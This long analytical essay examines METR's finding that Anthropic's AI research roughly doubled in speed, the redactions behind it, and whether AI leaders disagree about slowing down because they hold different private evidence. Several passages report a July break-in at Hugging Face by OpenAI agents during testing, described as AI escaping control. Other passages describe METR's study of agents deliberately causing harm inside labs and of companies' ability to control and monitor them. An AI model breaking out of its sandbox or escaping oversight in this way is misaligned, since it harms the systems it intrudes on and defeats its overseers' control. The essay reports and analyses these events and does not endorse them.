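Anthropic had at least three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, when METR published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October respectively, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Model 2 had therefore been finished for more than three months when the findings came out.

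Four days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) describes as two variants of one underlying model. Model 2 was internal for roughly three to four months if they came from it, and was still internal if they came from a later model.

The public may also be unable to use a model after its developer announces it. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* reports that Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but at first gave access only to selected organisations for cybersecurity work. Other people could read about its abilities but not test them. Even in 2022, Anthropic had a model that it did not release, according to METR's data. The first version of Claude came out in March 2023.

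### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's team worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The long extracts that thezvi reproduces list what Anthropic showed it:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks
- records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, both in pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data) and in reinforcement learning (a later stage that rewards good answers)
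- the computing power used for training in different areas
- headcount, and which members of staff contributed to which advances
- spending on AI agents, and the amount of code staff produced
- staff surveys on how much AI helped them
- internal documents about research that AI had done on its own
- forecasts of a future model's results

METR also interviewed about 15 key Anthropic staff. The interviews covered a wide range of topics agreed in advance but left out particularly sensitive ones, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to provide relevant information. Two Anthropic researchers met frequently with the METR team, collected data and ran analyses for it. METR believes they know more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring how AI speeds up the company's research. Their help made the assessment better informed but also made METR dependent on the company for much of its material.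 Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

In exchange for this access, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the roughly 100-page report. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. METR takes no payment for such work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although AI companies give it access and tokens (free use of their models). An evaluator that relies on companies to keep inviting it has some reason not to offend them, but in this case METR reached a conclusion more alarming than its own staff had expected.

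### How much faster Anthropic's models improved

METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score for comparing models' general capability. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation of how the two indexes differ. His best guess was that Anthropic's has more coding tasks and more tasks in which a model acts as an agent, while Epoch's depends more on progress in mathematics at the higher end.

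The method compares how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. METR's central estimate was that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterward. If the index had been rising by 10 points a year, for example, it would now rise by 19. By that estimate, Anthropic made nearly two years of progress at the old rate in a single year. This does not mean the models became 1.9 times as capable or as useful.

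METR gave several ranges for this figure, which answer different questions:

| Estimate of acceleration | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Anthropic's models on the AECI since October 2025, including unreleased ones |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The lowest and highest results when METR analysed the benchmarks in other ways |
| 1.4 times | The result when METR included models from other developers |
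| About 2 times, possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 | METR's overall judgment after seeing all the evidence, including what Anthropic redacted |

The confidence interval reflects statistical noise, assuming that METR chose the right method. Lorica reports a wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, which shows how much the choice of method can matter. But the extremes are unusual. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR tried different statistical methods and sets of benchmarks and left out certain models, and almost every version gave a figure near two.

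The lower result with other developers' models has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, in which case its progress sped up more than the frontier's. Or its models may have been less tuned to the benchmarks than rival models were. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check this part of the argument. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result but was convinced by it.

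The philosopher Toby Ord also argues that the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before, but for a different reason. Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability, which he counts separately. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. He thinks they are so prominent because Anthropic let METR publish them.

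### How much of the acceleration AI caused

The 1.9 figure includes faster progress from every cause, while AI R&D acceleration counts only the speed-up that comes from AI systems doing part of the research and development. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. If Anthropic's overall rate of progress is 1.9 times its old rate, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing at roughly 1.2 times its old rate.

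METR is confident that training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the scores to start rising faster. Anthropic's use of it was growing, but no faster than before, so it cannot easily explain the change. This is compatible with Ord's point about Mythos, because a company whose total computing power grows steadily can still put an unusually large share of it into one model, which would make the scores jump.

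Other causes, such as hiring, new data or a research breakthrough, probably mattered a lot in late 2025. According to Rodriguez, METR thought these causes could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. The timing also fits AI as a cause, since the scores began to climb faster at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. One researcher told METR that colleagues were finding promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked.

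AI still mostly assists human researchers. Staff told METR that fully autonomous AI work was not yet the main source of research progress, although METR saw signs that it would soon play a larger role. METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. It is not confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

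The 80% figure is the hardest of METR's results for an outsider to assess. Anthropic was changing many things at once, so the fact that two things happened at the same time is weak evidence that one caused the other. The company also redacted most of the reasoning behind the figure.

### Why reports of twelvefold productivity are weak evidence

Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure staff gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The figures come from interviews and informal polls on Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole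 company.

Suppose a researcher's project takes 100 hours, half spent writing code and half waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes her coding twelve times as fast and leaves the experiments unchanged, the project takes about 54 hours. She may truthfully report a twelvefold gain in coding even though she finishes projects less than twice as fast. If her colleagues also speed up and they all have to share the same computers, the waits may get longer.

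People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on real tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI tools. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* reports that the programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but they took 19% longer when they could use it, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. Most of them used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the trial doesn't show how useful the models of 2026 are, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

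Researchers had raised similar doubts about Anthropic's earlier surveys. When Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked exactly what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. The post also asked for the company's own view of the speed-up, and the views of key people such as Jared Kaplan, in terms precise enough to compare. A considered estimate from someone who has seen all the data would be more useful than an average of quick answers.

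Measures of output don't rely on self-assessment, but they have other problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before, and he used standard economic models of how coding combines with other work. If AI writes longer programs to do the same job, his figure is too high. He says that some of his METR colleagues disagree with him, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

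### What the unreleased models added

Part of the value of METR's access can be measured by comparing its estimate of acceleration with Anthropic's. In its published system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR estimated 1.9 and attributed the difference to its use of data from newer, unreleased models. The difference is small, and 1.7 lies well inside METR's confidence interval, so anyone who had read and believed the card already knew most of what the benchmark scores showed.

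The newer models mattered more for interpreting the scores. Published results showed that something had changed with Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used them to estimate that Anthropic had made at least half a year's normal progress in two months, and asked whether this was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. thezvi acknowledges that, judging by public models alone, one could reasonably argue that progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise continued at the same rate.

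Someone who can test the next few models before their release will find out sooner than the public whether progress has sped up or one model was exceptional. Suppose an index has been rising by 1 point a month (again an invented figure), then rises by 12 points over six months instead of 6. Perhaps one exceptional model added the extra 6 points, or perhaps the rate has doubled. Over the following six months, the index should rise by about 6 points if it was one model and by 12 if the rate has doubled.

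thezvi writes that once the internal models are included, nobody can maintain that there was only a jump. That seems right about a jump followed by the old rate of progress. It does not rule out Ord's reading, in which there was a jump and also a smaller acceleration. The unreleased models therefore strengthen the case that progress has sped up more than they settle by how much.

Any delay before release also leaves the public further behind when progress is faster. At 1.9 times the old rate, a three-month delay puts the public as far behind as a delay of almost six months would have before.

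### What readers still cannot check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for applying Anthropic's scaling policy, said this evidence was commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

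Publishing the missing evidence might not settle the disagreement. According to METR, in passages translated in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, much of the evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together. METR's own team disagreed, and the estimate of a doubling reflects what most of the people on the project believed. Two executives with full access could therefore, in good faith, have reached different conclusions about the pace of progress.

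The AECI also relies on well-specified tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming problems with a right answer, and models may have improved less at work where success is hard to define. METR adds that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more impressive than it is.

The estimate could also be too low. Some growth rates seemed to have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated the real-world effects of new models. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where progress on benchmarks has not sped up much, yet AI is now helping to solve problems that had stumped mathematicians for decades.

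METR's findings support Amodei's claim that AI is speeding up AI development, but match his timing less closely. In September he wrote that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer. METR dates the main change to October 2025 and has more tentative evidence of a further rise in recent months. Amodei may have meant results that Anthropic redacted, or the growing role of AI rather than benchmark scores.

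### Anthropic's reports on its own risk

Anthropic has a threshold for this kind of acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of published commitments about when its models require stronger safeguards. AI reaches the threshold when it speeds up research enough for the company to make two years of progress in one. By then Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

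In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic said that it did not believe its models had reached that point and that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". It invited METR to examine the claim. Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 when it ran the company's private numbers. If the figure was already that high in August, the statement was accurate, but the public could not have known how close Anthropic was to the threshold. The uncertainty in such measurements is also many times larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2.

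In its review of Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the company had not adequately supported its argument about the risks of automated research. METR found that a staff survey was of little use as evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. It also found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

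The reviewers had seen material that the public had not when they wrote this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists an internal review of the report, some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration, and details of how the company followed up the survey. Secret evidence is not necessarily strong, and METR still found the argument weak after seeing some of it.

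After METR's November assessment, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic then said the same in an IPO filing and was still considering the implications. The company based this partly on the current pace and partly on a forecast about its next models, and outsiders cannot check that forecast.

### Who was surprised

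METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The team explained in its report that each further advance usually takes more effort than the last and that progress depends heavily on computing power, so a clear speed-up would require a remarkable increase in something else. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies the risks of advanced AI, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He said he had been seriously wrong and now thought superintelligence was much more likely to arrive within one to two years. Shlegeris put the chance that companies would build superintelligence within the next year at about one in three.

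thezvi was surprised mainly by their surprise. People inside the labs had been "shouting from the rooftops" that their private information pointed to rapid progress, he writes, so outsiders should have expected METR to find the same. He has a good deal of public evidence on his side. Anthropic had described agents that run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents, and about six weeks before METR's report it had estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

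Outsiders nevertheless had reasons to discount what they heard. An AI company can gain from appearing to make rapid progress, and the surveys it cited were poor evidence. Outsiders also could not tell how much data supported a claim, the problem Aumann illustrated with his coin example. The same claim carried more weight coming from METR, which had seen the data and had no shares to sell.

The strong reaction is good evidence of an information asymmetry, in which one party has relevant evidence that another lacks. Well-informed specialists changed their forecasts a great deal after METR, which they trusted, reviewed evidence from inside Anthropic. But they received mostly METR's judgment, because Anthropic had redacted the evidence that METR found most convincing. Some may also have paid too little attention to evidence that was already public, as thezvi suggests.

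### Access to other companies

METR's November assessment covers only Anthropic, so it does not show whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI has sped up by a similar amount or has an unreleased model as strong as Anthropic's.

METR has had some access to all four, though SpaceXAI's may have been narrower. METR's first Frontier Risk Report studied the danger that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside an AI company. For that report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies also showed METR non-public evidence about how well they could control their agents. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control over the public report. Backlist's *METR’s first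 Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's account of these terms.

That work shows that competing labs will let the same outsider see their internal models. It examined whether agents might cause harm and whether companies could stop them, so it cannot replace a study of how fast each company's models are improving. METR also investigated OpenAI's agents in August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. By its own account, OpenAI is making strong progress towards an AI system able to advance AI research by March 2028.

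METR does not name SpaceXAI as a participant in the Frontier Risk Report. METR's *Featured Research* lists the company, under the name xAI, among those that have provided access and tokens for METR's evaluations and research. Such access can be enough to test a model, but it does not necessarily include the training records, forecasts and staff interviews on which METR based its findings about Anthropic.

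## Whether the leaders have different evidence from one another

METR's findings leave little doubt that Anthropic knows things the public does not. This does not show that such knowledge divides the leaders, most of whom run companies with secrets of their own. Private evidence can explain the split only if the leaders who want pacing have seen something that its opponents have not, and the opponents would move towards pacing if they saw it.

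Amodei certainly knows things about Claude that Zuckerberg does not. But if Zuckerberg would still oppose a common slowdown after reading all of Anthropic's files, his ignorance of them is not why he opposes it now.

The evidence would also have to be strong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two people both start at a 0.1% chance that AI will kill everyone, and private evidence moves one of them to 10%. That person's odds have gone from 1:999 to 1:9, so the evidence must be 111 times as likely if AI will kill everyone as if it won't. Test results showing rapid progress can hardly be that strong, because AI could improve rapidly and still remain under control. Records of AI systems escaping control would be stronger evidence, but the best-known case, the Hugging Face break-in, became public in July.

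If the hypothesis is right, leaders whose companies are closer to the frontier should be more inclined to support pacing. People who see the same company's evidence should largely agree, and people who see no company's evidence should be less worried. Opposition to pacing should also have weakened after METR published its findings on 5 November.

### Who can see what

| Who | Private evidence they have | What they mostly lack |
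|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Altman, Hassabis, Musk, Zuckerberg | Their own company's internal models, training records and incidents | The same records from rival labs |
| Huang | Chip orders, customers' plans and Nvidia's own models | Customers' tests of their unreleased models |
| US officials | Some companies' models before full release | Day-to-day records of how labs use AI in research |
| METR | Internal models at four companies, and much more about Anthropic | Comparable data on the pace of progress elsewhere |

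Huang is in an unusual position because he can see from chip orders how much computing power AI companies expect to need. This is evidence about their expectations more than about what their models can do. But he also has evidence that AI is powerful. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that after OpenAI unveiled its model GPT-6 Astra in early September, he spoke openly of the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. He opposes a slowdown, though he is about as impressed by current models as the people who want one.

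The US government has seen some evidence from several labs. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in mid-2026 to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 because officials decided that it had capabilities similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. Trump nevertheless rejected a slowdown. Axios quotes his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, giving the reason in September: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In the delay rule, this is an argument about g, the gain to rivals, and testing American models would not settle it. It is unclear how much of what the officials learned reached Trump.

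Evidence also spreads between companies. Rivals can test a model once its developer releases it, researchers who change jobs remember what their old employer could do, and outsiders affected by an incident learn about it directly. According to Nolan, Hugging Face detected and contained the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

### Whether support rises with closeness to the frontier

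The leaders' positions roughly fit this prediction. In September OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had produced a proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of seven questions in mathematics. In November an Anthropic mathematician claimed another such proof, made with Claude. The heads of both companies want pacing. Zuckerberg does not, and thezvi wrote in *AI #191* that Meta's model Muse Wonder had turned out to be oversold. Huang, whose main business is chips, is the industry's firmest opponent of pacing.

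Outsiders cannot measure the gaps between companies well because public rankings compare only released models. Anthropic alone had three unreleased models when METR published its report. Meta might be further behind than its products suggest, or it might have a much better model in training.

Even an exact ranking of the companies would be weak evidence, because there are so few leaders to compare. Among the heads of five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta), only Zuckerberg opposes a common slowdown. If closeness to the frontier had nothing to do with their views, the lone opponent would still head the last-placed company one time in five. So if Meta is last, that match is at most five times as probable if closeness affects their views as it would be by chance.

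The same match could have other explanations. A company that is behind may have more to lose from limits agreed by those ahead of it, and people who feared advanced AI early may have been especially keen to build a leading lab themselves. Musk's support for pacing could in principle help to separate these explanations if SpaceXAI also trails the leaders. But his endorsement of Amodei's essay was three words long, too short to show how much of it he accepts.

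### Disagreement inside companies

People at the same company also disagree, though their evidence should differ much less. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". Mint reports that two current Anthropic employees replied to his posts in agreement.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, also backed Coxon in public. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. But he also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, and he did not resign. Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree about the danger but disagree about whether a worried person should keep working at a lab that is racing. Claude's test results can't be used to settle that question,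 because it depends on what the other labs would do if Anthropic's most careful people left.

Anthropic's staff also disagree about capabilities. According to thezvi, 58% of them expected Claude to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize by 2027. Though an outsider, he was more confident in Claude than many of the staff, and thought the figure should have been over 95%.

Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed the July letter, and seven weeks later Zuckerberg publicly opposed an industry-wide slowdown. They may not disagree, because the letter calls only for the means to slow down, and Zuckerberg could want those means and still think nobody should use them yet.

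Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, is a better comparison. On 22 November he wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" (Lichtenberg, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, 2026). He thought it was clear that models would become able to automate all AI research, and he thought humanity could hardly keep control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". He added that a good outcome probably requires the whole industry to depart from its "default path" (quoted in TheWrap, *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*). In September, Zuckerberg had said that it was up to each company to make its own technology safe (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026).

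Wang and Zuckerberg presumably see the same models, but Wang did not present himself as a dissenter. The next day he praised Zuckerberg's record on safety, and Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026) points out that Wang's original post did not specify what the industry should change. The two men differ in tone and emphasis, and perhaps in how much they expect from companies acting separately.

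Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind disagreed about METR's November report. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, describes the doubts of David Holtz at OpenAI and Seb Krier at Google DeepMind, who were both speaking for themselves. The sceptics complained that the report lacked empirical rigour, largely because Anthropic had redacted so much, and that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, had both signed the July letter. Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

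The essay's author accepts that Anthropic has sped up but disputes what follows from that. In "weak recursion", a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself, as when ironworkers used iron tools to make iron. In "strong recursion", a technology plans and builds its successor on its own, which has never happened as far as anyone knows. The author sees ample evidence of weak recursion at AI companies and almost none of strong recursion. For instance, METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and humans probably still do much of the specifying.

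The author adds that training compute, which METR ruled out as the cause of the speed-up, is only part of the computing power that AI research uses. AI companies also use a great deal of it to run models that write code, design experiments and produce training data, and this use has grown enormously since METR's baseline period. If so, companies are partly buying AI's contribution to research, which can grow only as fast as their budgets allow. The acceleration would still be real, but it would be less likely to run away. People with much the same data can therefore agree that progress has doubled in speed but disagree about whether that is a reason to restrict AI research.

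Colleagues do not have identical evidence. After the July break-in, OpenAI encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted its own researchers' access to it, so most of its staff could not examine the most alarming system the company had made. Policy staff may also never read the training records. Still, these disagreements show that people who see the same company's evidence can reach different conclusions. They do not show whether the chief executives would disagree less if they could read one another's files.

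### Whether people without private evidence are worried

Many outsiders are no calmer than the people who run AI labs, which suggests that secret evidence is not the main cause of alarm. The blog Astral Codex Ten cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or higher. They answered in 2024, so results from the internal models of 2026 cannot have influenced them.

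The three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI, disagree about its dangers. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and has put the chance that it destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%. Yoshua Bengio began campaigning the same year, and is a clearer example of an outsider than Hinton because he was not working for a major AI company. Yann LeCun, who now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, is not worried. All three helped invent the same methods and know the same research, so they are at least as good an example of informed disagreement as Amodei and Huang.

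Much of the general public is also worried. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column, cites a September poll in which a majority favoured halting the development of superintelligence immediately, and another in which 63% thought the technology could destroy humanity. The column does not name the pollsters, and answers to such questions depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Few respondents could have had private evidence, though they had heard warnings from people who did.

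Astral Codex Ten concludes that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside. The survey alone cannot establish that without a matching survey of company staff. It also measured concern about AI, not support for a slowdown. In it, 72% wanted more priority for AI safety research, a policy Huang could accept without changing his mind about pacing.

Outsiders also disagree among themselves. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were far less worried than most of these researchers. Still, people can be alarmed without secret evidence. Such evidence could have made leaders who were already worried more alarmed, or influenced when they acted. Amodei had discussed the danger for years before he asked anyone to slow down.

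### What opponents said after METR's report

On 5 November, METR published some of the evidence that only Anthropic had held, making it available to opponents of pacing. Ryan Greenblatt and other specialists revised their estimates to say that superintelligence might arrive sooner. If Huang and Zuckerberg opposed a slowdown because they did not know how fast Anthropic was progressing, they should have revised their views in the same direction.

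Huang's earlier views make it hard to tell whether the leaders have different evidence. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, notes that in August Huang thought labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control, and that in September he told CBS there was no risk of AI ending the world by 2030. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* reports that he advised developing it "as fast as we can". His position may have hardened less than Dina suggests, because the August and September remarks answer different questions, and in mid-September he was still telling companies to stop if they felt out of control.

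If he meant 0% literally, no evidence could change his mind, because under Bayes' rule a probability of zero stays at zero. More likely, he meant that the risk is too small to matter by 2030, in which case evidence could still change his mind.

By early December, he showed no sign of having changed his position. In a written statement to Congress, quoted in L.A. Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026), he called it imperative that America win the global AI competition. At an Nvidia conference in Washington on 2 December, he said the United States should speed up AI development despite worries about cyberattacks, according to World Journal's *黃仁勳再赴國會後驚喜現身GTC 自嘲離職2周「你們可能沒聽說」*.

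He also argued that faster development makes AI safer. TMTPost's *黄仁勋现身英伟达GTC大会，呼吁加快AI技术发展* connects this to his support for open models, which many outside researchers can test and improve. At the same event he called for stronger safeguards on AI agents. EconoTimes' *Jensen Huang Calls for Stronger AI-Agent Safeguards at GTC Washington, D.C* (2026) lists minimum permissions, continuous monitoring and hostile tests in simulations of real environments. He therefore thinks agents are risky enough to need precautions, and that companies can take them without slowing down.

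His silence about METR's findings may mean little. He was out of his job for 11 days in November, and on 1 December members of Congress questioned him for more than 11 hours, mainly about chip smuggling and his private life, as The Straits Times' *‘We love you, Jensen’* reports. Nobody is known to have asked him whether Anthropic's progress had changed any of his estimates.

Zuckerberg's position also appears unchanged since September, when he said companies could pause over safety concerns without an industry-wide slowdown, as The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reports. He also thought labs face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. On 23 November Wang still described Zuckerberg's policy as a call for all labs to put the vast majority of their computing power into serving people rather than recursive self-improvement. That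 is an older argument and not a reply to METR, although the policy would slow recursive self-improvement if every lab followed it.

Wang's own warning came 17 days after METR's report, but he was responding to something else. According to Lichtenberg, he wrote it after Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician, claimed a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. Other mathematicians had not yet checked the proof. Expansión reports that Pachocki had also publicly proposed common limits on AI development a few hours before Wang posted. The strongest warning from inside Meta thus followed public news from a rival company.

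Opponents of delay can accept the evidence without changing their policy, because faster progress raises both sides of the delay rule. In the earlier example in which rivals gain a lot, r × L was 20 and c + g was 35. Suppose AI progress doubles in speed and this doubles r, because there is less time to fix problems. It may also double c and g, because each month of waiting now gives up twice as much progress. The comparison is then 40 against 70, so an opponent who fully accepts METR's report still opposes delay. The report should have changed the minds only of people who opposed pacing because they thought progress was slow. Neither Huang nor Zuckerberg has publicly given that as his main reason.

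### Zuckerberg's remark to staff and Altman's change of tone

In July, Zuckerberg reportedly told Meta's staff that AI agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. Anthropic's leaders were seeing the opposite at about that time, so his remark may be the most direct sign that the two companies had different evidence. Because he was speaking to employees, he had less reason to choose his words for regulators.

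In January he had told investors that 2026 would be "a big year for delivering personal superintelligence". With expectations that high, he could be disappointed and still believe that AI is improving very fast. He may also have been talking about Meta's agents in particular, and so judging his own company's progress rather than the frontier's.

Zuckerberg's actions since then do not suggest that he expects slow progress. Lichtenberg notes that Meta has raised the lower end of its planned spending for 2026 at every quarterly report this year, from $115 billion in January to $135 billion in October. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg expects people to be using superintelligence "in the next few years", which is not far from Amodei's forecast. He also objects in that essay to concentrating power in a few institutions and to the idea that this would make AI safe, and a more capable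 Claude would not obviously weaken either objection.

He also committed to the race before he had much evidence from Meta's new models. In an October interview, *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), he recalled deciding at the end of 2025 to spend $100 billion or $200 billion when "we haven't seen the models yet". He asked Wang whether Wang was sure it would work.

Altman's case seems at first to fit the hypothesis better. In the same month that OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in, he told reporters that pacing was in everyone's interest. OpenAI had the agents' records and the unreleased model, so its leaders could study the failure in more detail than anyone else, and may have found it more disturbing for that reason. Axios reports that the incident led OpenAI to pause parts of its frontier-model development.

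But OpenAI disclosed the main facts, and METR investigated the agents in August. Amodei gave the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting slower progress, although it happened at a rival company. Huang and Zuckerberg could read the same accounts that he did. If the break-in alarmed Amodei but not them, a difference in interpretation explains this better than a lack of information. Altman also had reasons to sound careful after an embarrassing failure of his own company's safeguards, but he has not always sounded grave since. In November, according to the L.A. Times, he told an interviewer that some things would go wrong but that "the overall trend is that huge value is being created".

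### Amodei and Hassabis at Davos

In January 2026, Amodei and Hassabis each ran a leading lab and could see its internal models, so they had comparable access to evidence. They still gave different forecasts at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Infinity Compliance's *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop* (2026) reports that Amodei thought AGI might be one or two years away. Hassabis had given it a 50% chance by 2030, and regarded five to ten years as realistic.

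The leaders' access is comparable but not identical, so private evidence may explain part of this gap. Amodei based his forecast on coding and AI research. He said that engineers at Anthropic let Claude write their code and then edited it, and that a model might do everything a software engineer does within six to twelve months. METR later dated Anthropic's acceleration to October 2025, so he could already have been seeing its effects when he made the forecast. But he had made a similarly early forecast the year before, which suggests that the newest results were not the only reason for his confidence.

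The two men agreed about pace much more than about dates. Hassabis said that "a slightly slower pace" would be good and would need coordination between companies. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline to his own and wished the world had that long. When the moderator suggested that he could simply slow down, Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar speed and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. Hassabis expected AGI later but was, if anything, more willing to slow down, so believing that powerful AI is close does not by itself lead a person to favour a slower pace.

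Eight months later Amodei, who still worried about China and had already wanted more time in January, asked companies to slow down anyway. He said two things had changed, the speed at which AI was improving AI and the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic held most of the evidence about how fast AI was improving AI, and METR's report later supported much of what Amodei said about it. Private evidence therefore probably helps explain why he called for a slowdown when he did. It explains much less about Huang and Zuckerberg, who already expected very capable AI and opposed a common slowdown for other reasons.

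## What companies disclose and what they withhold

AI companies decide which of their private evidence outsiders see. Anthropic let METR announce that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but redacted most of the evidence about the cause. Economists have worked out what an audience should conclude when someone withholds evidence. Their theory helps explain why even companies that want the public to believe them keep so much about AI progress private.

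### Why silence can count as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) study a seller who knows more about a product than the buyer does. The seller can stay silent but cannot lie, because the buyer can check whatever the seller discloses. If disclosure is also free, a sensible buyer assumes a silent seller has a bad product, so all sellers disclose except those with the worst products.

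The argument also applies to AI companies that want to look safe to a regulator. Suppose there are 60 such companies. AI R&D acceleration is 1 at 20 of them (AI has not sped up their research), 2 at another 20 and 3 at the remaining 20. The regulator knows how many companies have each figure but not which ones, and it worries more about companies it believes are faster.

- If nobody discloses, the regulator assumes that each company is average, at 2. Companies at 1 look more dangerous than they are, so they disclose.
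- The silent companies are now all at 2 or 3, with an average of 2.5. Companies at 2 look worse than they are, so they disclose too.
- Only the companies at 3 are still silent, and silence now means 3.

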